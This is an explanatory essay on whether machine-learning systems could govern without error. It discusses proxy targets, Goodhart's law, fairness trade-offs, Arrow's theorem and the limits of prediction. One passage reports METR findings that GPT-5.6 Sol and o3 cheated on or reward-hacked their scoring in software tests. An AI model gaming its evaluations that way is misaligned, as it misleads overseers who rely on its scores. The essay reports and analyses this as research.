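# Can Machine-Learning Systems Be Trusted to Govern Society Without Error?

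## Who says machines would govern better, and what exactly do they claim?

Government by algorithm, sometimes called algocracy, is the use of computer systems to make or shape decisions that bind a whole society, such as who gets a benefit, which company gets a contract, and where the police patrol. Public agencies have used software this way for decades. A bolder proposal is that machines should take over many of these decisions because they would make them better than people do, or, in the strongest version, without any mistakes.

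That proposal got a large audience on 7 July 2023, when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, presented nine humanoid robots to reporters at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. One question was whether robots might make more effective government leaders. Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot with a human-like face, answered that humanoid robots could lead with "a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders" because they do not have "the same biases or emotions" and can process a lot of data quickly, according to the shotlist of the footage, the United Nations' *ITU / Humanoid Robot Presser* (2023).

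*Robots take questions at Geneva press conference* (2023), the Associated Press account in The Independent, reports that an unnamed human panellist objected, pointing out that all of Sophia's data comes from people and would contain some of their biases. The Reuters account, in The Korea Times' *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023), attributes the disagreement to the robot's creator. The objector was probably David Hanson, the head of Hanson Robotics, who was on the stage with the robot. Sophia then said that humans and AI working together could "create an effective synergy".

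It is hard to establish how much of this came from software and how much from a writer. Hanson Robotics' page *Sophia* calls the robot in part a "science fiction character" and says that software generates some of its replies alone, while writers script others and staff help to steer. In a separate set of answers, the company states that prepared speeches combine script and AI under a technician's supervision, and that most other conversation is autonomous. The reports from Geneva do not establish which mode was running that day. Reuters mentions that many of the robots had recently received generative AI upgrades, and DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) notes delays that the organisers blamed on the internet connection. Either way, the answer is poor evidence about government, because it is either company publicity or a software reworking of what people have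 written about robots and leaders, and the robot gave a different answer after one objection.

### An older idea

Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" presents the boldest version of the claim that machines would govern better. Great computers known as the Machines plan the world's production, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small things go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel industry producing too much. The official in charge of the world economy suspects sabotage or a fault. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines have made no mistake. She thinks they are arranging minor losses for people who oppose them, because they have calculated that humanity needs the Machines to stay in control. Nobody in the story can check that calculation or say what future the Machines are working towards.

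The real projects were more modest and dealt with economic planning. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed an institute for information transmission in Moscow, proposed a computer network to process information and control the Soviet economy. Soviet planners pursued the idea under the name OGAS. It worried officials in Washington, including Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, who warned that by 1970 the USSR might be running whole industries by feedback control with "self-teaching computers". The Soviet state never built the full network.

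Chile got further between 1971 and 1973. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed Project Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government to bring production figures from factories to the officials who managed the economy. In 1972, the government used parts of it to get through a strike by forty thousand truck drivers. Officials still made the decisions themselves, and the military coup of 1973 ended the project, so it offers no evidence about what happens when a system makes decisions in their place.

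In 2013, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made a milder proposal, which he called "algorithmic regulation". Legislators would set the goals, rights and limits in law, and agencies would constantly revise the detailed regulations based on results, as programmers revise code. Many later versions of the idea leave unclear whether elected officials would still choose the goals.

### The case for machine rule

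Steven James Bartlett, who works in psychology and philosophy, bases his argument in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on human weaknesses. He argues that people can keep only about seven unrelated items in mind at once, give or take two, yet a national leader has to weigh the interests of nearly 200 countries. He also points out that a US president, unlike a school bus driver, doesn't have to pass an exam. In his view, vested interests and emotion further distort leaders' judgement, and voters don't correct for this because many of them are more interested in enjoying the contest and the sense of belonging than in examining the policies.

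Bartlett's best argument is that machines can share what they learn more easily than people can. Each human generation has to relearn what the last one knew, and other drivers learn almost nothing from a driver's death in a freak accident. A network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson of one crash to every car. Bartlett imagines a government that learns the same way. He adds that people have already handed control to computers in advanced aircraft and financial transactions, mostly without complaint, because the computers save them from their own slowness and inattention.

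Other arguments strengthen Bartlett's case. Software has no relatives to hire and nothing to gain from a bribe, which was the attraction when Albania's government named an "AI minister" for public tenders in 2025. It doesn't get tired. If a ministry receives 40,000 letters about a planned road, software can read them all, while officials would sample a few hundred. It could also shorten the wait for decisions such as permits, which can take two years.

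Advocates of machine government are right about most of what they say about people, but their claims about machines have less support. Human failings show that government could be improved, but they don't show that any particular system would improve it. Advocates also tend to compare real politicians, who have records, with a machine nobody has built. Software with no interests of its own still follows the aim somebody gave it, and that person may have plenty of interests. The network that spreads a lesson to every car would spread a faulty lesson just as fast.

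Bartlett more or less acknowledges a larger gap in his argument. He sets aside the debate over what good government is and assumes that any enlightened view of it would include being intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. He may be right, but a government can be all of these while pursuing an aim that half the country rejects, and much of politics is argument about aims. His table of presidential IQs, credited to a "Lovenstein Institute", deserves no weight. The scores were supposedly derived from speeches, writings and voice stress.

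He does not claim the machines would be perfect. He expects "false starts and mistakes" and shortcomings that nobody can foresee, and he thinks they are worth accepting. He also concedes that people might one day overcome their limitations without handing over control.

### What the polls asked

Surveys regularly make headlines by finding citizens who would replace their politicians with AI, but the results depend largely on how the question is worded. In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter of them preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). In 2021 the same center asked about giving some seats in national parliaments to an algorithm, and about half of the Europeans it polled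 were in favour. Both surveys predate the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so hardly any respondents had ever talked with a capable AI system.

Rasmussen Reports polled 1,496 likely US voters under 40 from 31 October to 2 November 2025, with the advocacy site StoppingSocialism.com (*Toplines*, 2025). 41% supported and 49% opposed a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Before the proposal, respondents heard that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of officials and politicians, and the question itself began "If AI continues to improve". The 41% is therefore younger voters' support for a hypothetical, better AI, given just after a reminder of public discontent with human government. Similar lead-ins preceded questions on letting an AI determine individual rights (36%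 in favour) and control the world's largest militaries (35%).

News reports can also change the figures. The Washington Times (2025) cited commentators who said that at least six in ten respondents opposed handing over these decisions. In the published results, 49% were opposed on policy and 56% on each of the other two. Opposition reaches about six in ten only if one counts the undecided as opponents.

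Enthusiasm is lower when people are asked about existing AI. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how much they trust AI to make unbiased decisions and ethical decisions. Thirty-two percent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for unbiased decisions, and 23% did for ethical ones. This does not contradict the Rasmussen result, because YouGov sampled adults of all ages and asked about trust, but it does suggest that Sophia's claim about bias has persuaded a minority.

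The most informative answers come from Global Dialogues, an international survey run by the Collective Intelligence Project. Its ninth round reached 1,103 people in 69 countries. They were recruited online, two-thirds were under 35, and the sample was not meant to represent any nation. The project reports that 36.6% of people think AI could make better decisions for them than the politicians they elect. But when it asked ninth-round respondents how they would most like their community to handle its decisions, only 3.7% chose having an AI decide for them. Only 8.4% chose having another human decide for them, so the reluctance is not specific to machines. About half (49.7%) wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said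 it should never set a criminal sentence. Many of these people evidently had objections unrelated to accuracy, and one widely endorsed reason was that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

Trust in a chatbot is easy to confuse with belief that it could govern well, as two Collective Intelligence Project publications show. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% think AI could make better decisions. *Democracy and AI* instead gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure may come from a different question or be a mistake, so 37% is safer to use. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also found that 55% trust AI chatbots, while only about 34% trust the companies that make them. This is awkward for anyone who hopes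 to replace untrustworthy rulers with a machine, since a company would have to build and run it.

### What kind of machine, and how much power

"AI" in these polls could mean almost any kind of software, including rule-based systems, which apply rules their programmers wrote. Such a system might pay a set amount to any household with two children and an income below a certain line. When a payment is wrong, an official with access to the code can look for the rule that produced it. Several famous failures of automated government involved this kind of software, so they are evidence about careless automation more than about machine learning.

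A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour its developers fit to data. They collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old benefit claims labelled by whether they proved fraudulent. They choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the model's outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. An agency then runs the model on new claims whose outcomes are unknown. No programmer wrote the rule the model applies, and often no one can state it. How well the model performs depends on whether the old records were right and whether the new cases resemble them.

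Today's proposals for machine government mostly involve language models and agents. A language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on text and answers in text. It is usually called an agent when it has tools and permission to act, so that it can send a payment or change an entry in a register.

Delegation means handing a decision to a system, and it comes in three degrees. The system may advise, for example by summarising a case for an official who then decides. It may recommend a decision, which a person then signs. Or it may decide by itself, for example by stopping a payment without anyone reviewing the case. In practice, recommending can differ little from deciding, because an official who signs 500 recommendations a day is probably not reading them.

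### Three claims and three tests

People who say machines would govern better may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that machines help officials. Cybersyn was based on this claim, and half of the ninth-round Global Dialogues respondents wanted the same sort of help for themselves. The second, which Bartlett makes, is that machines decide better on average. The strongest is that machines decide without error. Hardly anyone defends it explicitly, but it is usually implied in talk of decisions free from bias and emotion, or in the promise of "the best decisions" at the end of Sophia's answer. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, who surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, sensibly treated AI that helps members of parliament and AI that decides in their place as separate issues.

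The claims need different evidence. Showing that a machine helps officials requires comparing officials who have it with officials who don't. Showing that it decides better than officials on average requires its decisions and theirs on the same cases, plus an agreed standard for a good decision. A single error would disprove the claim that it never errs, but no number of correct decisions could prove it.

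Suppose that officials get 10% of a million benefit decisions wrong and a machine gets 4% wrong. The machine is much better on average, but it still makes 40,000 wrong decisions. The people affected may not be among the 100,000 whom the officials would have failed, and they may have something in common, such as an unusual kind of job that the old records hardly covered. Whether it is better to replace the officials depends on who these people are and what happens to them next, which the average error rate doesn't show.

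Any proposal to hand decisions to machines can therefore be tested in three ways. The first test is whether the machine has the right aim. A machine's specification states what it is to achieve and what it must not do, in a form it can act on. A benefits system whose only aim is to minimise fraud could succeed completely by refusing every doubtful claim. This would be a specification failure, because the system would be doing what its designers asked, but they would have asked for the wrong thing.

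In a narrower sense, an error is a decision that is wrong by the system's own stated aim, as when the fraud detector stops an honest person's payment because her employer misspelt her name. Accuracy figures measure only this kind of error.

Another question is whether anyone can find and correct a wrong decision. The woman whose payment stopped has to learn that a system stopped it and why, and then reach a person with the power to restart it. An agency that believes the strongest of the three claims, that its system makes no errors, has little reason to pay for an appeals office. Without that office, it loses a way to discover that the claim is false. Whether a machine could have the right to rule people is a separate question of legitimacy.

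## Can the aims of a society be written down for a machine?

Developers can train a machine-learning system only if they give it a numerical target. The target can be the recorded outcomes of past cases, called labels, or a scoring rule, called a reward function, if the system can try different actions to raise its score. A health ministry may want a healthy population and a court may want justice, but no database records either directly. Developers therefore use a stand-in that has already been recorded, called a proxy, such as hospital spending or arrests. Nearly every target for a government system would be a proxy.

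Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare specifying a machine's goals to writing a contract. An ideal contract would specify what an employee must do in every situation. Nobody can write one, so real contracts have gaps, which custom, courts and common sense help to fill. Reward functions have gaps too, but software doesn't automatically have an employee's sense of what the boss would obviously object to.

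Language models have weakened that last point. A minister could tell one in ordinary English to distribute housing fairly, and it would probably make sensible guesses about what she meant. But its developers also trained it on proxies, such as how highly people rated its answers. Her instruction also doesn't specify whether to help the poorest first or those who have waited longest.

### Cost in place of illness

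Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. This extra care is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care.

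The software treated Black and White patients almost equally in forecasting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour. The failure was in the specification, because less money was spent on Black patients' care and even an accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill they were.

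The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. A better-known rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation, which replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. That rise measures the size of the gap, and none of the new labels achieved it.

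Changing the label also made the software worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs when it predicted cost, but 12.1% when it predicted illness. An insurer that wants to find expensive patients would keep the old label, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It cut the bias by 84% by using a label that combined health and cost. A bad proxy can therefore be fixed, but someone must first notice it by comparing it with a second measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test. A newer method, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, aims to identify the less biased label from a sample of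 only 1,024 patients. It compares recorded outcomes, so it can't help with an aim missing from the records.

### Goodhart's law

The hospital's proxy was a poor match from the start, but even a good proxy tends to get worse once people or machines pursue it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

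In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a target can fail to serve its purpose, and hospital waiting times can illustrate them all. A ministry that rewards the hospital with the shortest waits may be rewarding a lucky month. Shorter waits usually mean better care, but that may stop being true at five minutes, when doctors barely examine anyone. A hospital can also shorten its waiting list by closing the list, without treating anyone. And staff who know the target may keep patients in ambulances so that the official wait doesn't start. Contracts can create such targets too. For example, Medicare pays companies to review treatment requests and bases part of their pay on the spending they prevent.

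Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much damage can result when a target leaves something out. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the site's total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

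Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts attention towards its targets, the site can pass through 5 units of each, for a total of 20, the highest possible. The system keeps going because its own score, which counts only revenue and engagement, is 10 and can still rise. It ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and nothing else. Its score and the site's total value are then both 14.1, so the total is lower than at the start.

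Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem for cases where what people value, *U*, depends on *L* attributes of the world and the system's target covers fewer than *L* of them. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps improving its score will eventually push *U* below any given level. In the website example, the loss stops at 14.1 because a negative amount of diversity wouldn't free any more attention. But the theorem covers worlds in which sacrificing more of a neglected attribute always frees something for the target.

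The result depends on several assumptions. More of each attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The system pushes its score as high as possible, and nobody ever changes the target. Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with *U* above any given level is compact.) Finally, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

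No benefits office has software with that much power. Such software can't trade away the country's clean air to process claims faster, so the theorem doesn't show that every incomplete target ends in ruin. But it does rule out the common reassurance that a system must be safe to push harder because it has produced good results so far, since the website also improved at first.

Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much harm as leaving something out of the target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can stay at a halfway point, with a small penalty each turn, or go on to a goal that brings a large reward but then imposes a long wait. If the target rewards being halfway even slightly, the highest-scoring plan can be to stay there forever. A safety regulator would risk the same mistake if it rewarded inspections as well as safety.

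There is also direct evidence that recent models exploit the way they are scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Under METR's normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting cheating as success raised the figure to more than 270 hours, which is over twenty times as long and beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

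These were programming tests, so they don't show how often a model would cheat in a tax office. In earlier tests, reported in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 exploited its scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. This was more than 43 times as common on a second set, and on one task it eventually happened in every run. METR thinks the reason may be that the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. If seeing the scoring function was the reason, governments could have the same problem, because they normally have to publish the rules they decide by.

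### When fair aims conflict

Some aims would conflict even if developers found a perfect measure for each. The best-known case involves COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe to score how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe answered that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

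Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings follow from one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags.

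The equation follows from counting. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each, but their base rates are 20% and 40%.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the system flags (70%) | 140 | 280 |
| All flagged people, if 60% of them reoffend | 233 | 467 |
| Flagged people who won't reoffend | 93 | 187 |
| People who won't reoffend | 800 | 600 |
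| False positive rate | about 12% | about 31% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group. The system could lower that group's false positive rate to 12% and keep PPV at 0.6, but it would then miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

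In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When the rates differ this much, flags that are equally reliable for both groups must produce unequal error rates. The same holds for a human judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk. Only perfect prediction would avoid this conflict, and whether a learning system could come close is a question about statistical error.

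The equation doesn't show whether COMPAS was fair. It leaves open which kind of equality matters most, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A false positive is a serious injustice if the person flagged gets a longer sentence, but it may do little harm if they get help finding work.

The equation also does not show that the base rates are correct. Records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police watch and arrest, so they are a proxy too. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a system can satisfy either of these fairness criteria and still preserve a bias already in the records. The hospital software passed a similar test, since its scores predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients.

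### When people disagree

So far the problem has been to satisfy one set of wishes, but a society has many. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide how their town should use some spare money. Ana ranks a clinic first, a school second and a tax cut third. Ben prefers the school, then the tax cut, then the clinic. Chloe prefers the tax cut, then the clinic, then the school.

Suppose three voters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must choose between a clinic, a school and a tax cut for their town. Ana and Chloe prefer the clinic to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the clinic, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the town votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes decides the result. The tax cut wins if the first vote is between the clinic and the school, and the clinic wins if the first vote is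 between the school and the tax cut. A machine that set the order would be choosing the winner, even if it counted every vote correctly.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered every rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and showed that none can meet all four of the following conditions. The rule should produce a consistent ranking whatever preferences people have. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should agree. The collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should always get their way.

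Democracies function despite this, and there are ways around it. For example, majority cycles don't occur if everyone agrees on how the options line up from left to right and prefers those closer to their own position. A rule can also factor in how strongly people feel, but then someone has to decide how to compare Ana's wish for a clinic with Ben's dislike of it. More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the rule, whoever or whatever carries it out.

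### Learning the aim from people

Perhaps nobody has to write the aim down. Developers can show people pairs of answers or outcomes, ask which they prefer, and fit a model that predicts their choices. They then train the main system to score well according to that model. This is one of the standard ways of training language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists learning rewards from people among the main responses to bad objectives, along with limiting how hard a system optimises.

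Learning works well for things that people recognise but can't define, such as a polite letter. It is less reliable when people's choices reflect their circumstances. A system that inferred how much care Black patients wanted from how much they used would repeat the hospital's mistake. The learned model is also still a proxy. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimising harder against such a model first improved results and then made them worse, as happened on the website.

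Another question is whose choices count. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people as if they came from one person, and may not know that they have chosen a voting rule by doing so. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this rule is the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. B wins seven comparisons and A wins six, so B comes first, although three of the five people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won, so the method breaks Arrow's condition about third options.

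Vincent Conitzer and colleagues therefore argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. Developers would also have to decide who gives feedback and in what form. In the same year, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that common fitting methods can fail a basic requirement, that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the system should rank it higher. They also designed a method that meets this requirement. Social choice theory makes the choice of rule visible and eliminates some bad rules, but Arrow's theorem still applies, and the theory can't determine who should be allowed to vote.

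### Letting people vote on the rules

People can also judge a rule by living under it on a small scale. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this at DeepMind with a four-player investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player then chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so they earn more by keeping their coins and letting the others contribute.

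The researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. A second system then searched for the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds played for more money.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against a rule that gave players back only what their own contributions had earned. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. When inequality was greatest, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others, its share against this rival was 47.4%, too close to call. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them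 for each vote they won. Against these referees, the AI's rule won 63.3% of new players' votes.

The winning rule also rewarded contributions relative to what each person could afford, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. When the researchers replaced the imitations based on data from real people with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, the resulting rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richer one stopped contributing and the group earned less. Human voters preferred the original rule to this one by 57.2%.

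This is good evidence that a machine can find a popular rule that people might not have thought of. It is weaker evidence about government, because players knew the rules of the game, could see everyone's earnings and played for less than half an hour. A vote between two options also can't produce a cycle like the one in Ana's town. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protections to the target, as laws do, but someone would have to choose those protections. The researchers deny that their results support "AI government" and would leave elected representatives to put policies into practice.

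### Keeping the aim open

If nobody can write a complete aim, officials could start with a partial one and keep correcting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in their model, in which a person regularly reviews the results and then changes the target or switches the system off. Each new target should list what people most want more of at that moment, given what they already have. For the website, this would mean adding well-being to the target once it had become scarce.

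The guarantee holds only if the system does not waste resources. Otherwise, a tiny gain on the target could come with a huge loss elsewhere, and the only safe choice would be to switch the system off at once. People must also be able to see what happens to the things the target leaves out, which the hospital's managers could not do from cost figures, and they must keep the power to change the target.

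Other machines can help check whether a system meets its specification. Drawing on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that different models and mathematical proofs can catch many faults that one model misses, but that people must keep the authority to decide what the specification should require. Otherwise, a mistake in the specification can pass every check, because the checks only compare the system with the specification.

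The last condition is that the system must not change the world too much between one review and the next. If a parliament reviews a benefits system once a year and the system decides a million claims between reviews, a wrong aim can affect all of them before anyone votes to change it.

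## Can a learning system be free of error?

Even a system with exactly the right aim can make wrong decisions. Better data and better models reduce some causes of error, but they can't remove others.

### Where errors come from

Missing information is the hardest cause of error to remove. Suppose a benefits office records ten facts about each claimant, and all ten are the same for 1,000 people, 30 of whom are lying. Software that has only these facts can't tell the 30 from the rest. It makes 30 mistakes if it pays everyone and 970 if it refuses everyone, and any other rule would make at least 30 on average.

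Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question, it is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) over all cases, where *p* is the probability of "yes" given the recorded facts. In this group, *p* is 0.03 and so is the Bayes error. A faster computer or another million claims with the same ten facts would not change it. An eleventh fact, such as bank records, might lower it but would reduce privacy. But some facts don't exist yet when the system has to decide. For example, whether a tenant falls behind on the rent next year may depend on a factory closure that the employer hasn't yet considered.

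Limited data causes further errors. Suppose that 1% of claims are fraudulent in every occupation, and that the old records include 500 rare occupations with 12 claims each. By chance, about three of these occupations will contain two or more frauds, a recorded fraud rate of about 17% or more. If beekeeping is one of them, a model that uses the recorded rates without adjustment will treat honest beekeepers as suspects. Developers can make a model give less weight to small groups, but it will then be slower to detect a rare occupation in which fraud really is common.

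Records also go out of date. A model that learned from claims in 2019 would have no examples of a lockdown, when huge numbers of honest people claimed for the first time in the same few weeks. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the world changes and new cases no longer resemble the ones the system learned from.

Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. If fraudsters work out that a model flags claims without a phone number, they will add phone numbers. Zillow's house-price predictions affect sale prices, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general mathematical account of such cases, which they called performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the world, and the world then shifts because people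 use it.

Perdomo and colleagues treat a model with settings *θ* as producing its own distribution of cases, *D*(*θ*). Ordinary training minimises error on the old cases, but the error that matters is the error on *D*(*θ*). An office can keep retraining its model on the latest cases. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this retraining converges on a stable model if people's behaviour responds only weakly to the model. The office then has the best model for the cases its model produces, although a different model might have made fewer errors on the cases it would have produced.

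In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them. This accuracy is statistical, meaning roughly that events happen as often as the predictions imply, so individual predictions can still be wrong. He also found that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

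Suppose, for example, that 10% of petrol stations will run dry if the government predicts no shortage, and that each percentage point in its forecast causes enough panic buying to empty another 0.75% of stations. If it forecasts 10%, then 17.5% run dry and the forecast is wrong. The only correct forecast is 40%, because 10 + 0.75 × 40 = 40. A system that aimed only for accuracy would forecast 40%, and four times as many stations would run dry as if it had falsely predicted no shortage.

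### How predictable are people's lives?

Governments would like to know which children will struggle at school and which families will lose their homes. The best test of whether machine learning can predict this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and visited the families' homes to test the children and observe the neighbourhood.

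The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. Participants had to predict these outcomes for the other half. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine-learning methods designed for predictive accuracy.

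The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes no participant had seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the teams. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

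The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them barely improved accuracy. The teams tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were in families where the event happened. The models were therefore worst at identifying the families facing eviction, which are the ones a housing department would most want to find.

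Salganik and colleagues caution that the result covers six outcomes in one study. Some of the error probably came from limited data, because the organisers had removed geographic and genetic information for privacy, and the training set had only about 2,100 families for nearly 13,000 variables. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to investigate the causes of the error. They concluded in 2024 that people should expect unpredictability in many tasks like this one, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

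Stronger models with more data have done better on at least one outcome. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, which uses the architecture behind language models to represent people's lives as sequences of events, such as jobs and diagnoses. They used registers covering about six million people in Denmark. The model predicted more accurately than older methods which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, though it still made many mistakes. This suggests that some life outcomes can be predicted more accurately than those in the Fragile Families study. It doesn't show that eviction would be as predictable as death, which often follows years of recorded illness.

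### What 95% accuracy means

A system can be right in most cases and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose an office receives a million claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and has a test that is right 95% of the time for both fraudulent and honest claims. The test flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest claims, or 49,500. About 84% of the 59,000 flagged claims are therefore honest.

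This happens because the base rate of fraud is low, with 99 honest people for every fraudster. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a system that approved every claim would be right 99% of the time but would never catch a fraudster.

To accuse fewer innocent people, the office needs a test that is much more reliable on honest claims. The figures in the table are for a test that still catches 95% of frauds.

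| Accuracy on honest claims | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,500 | 84% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 1% |

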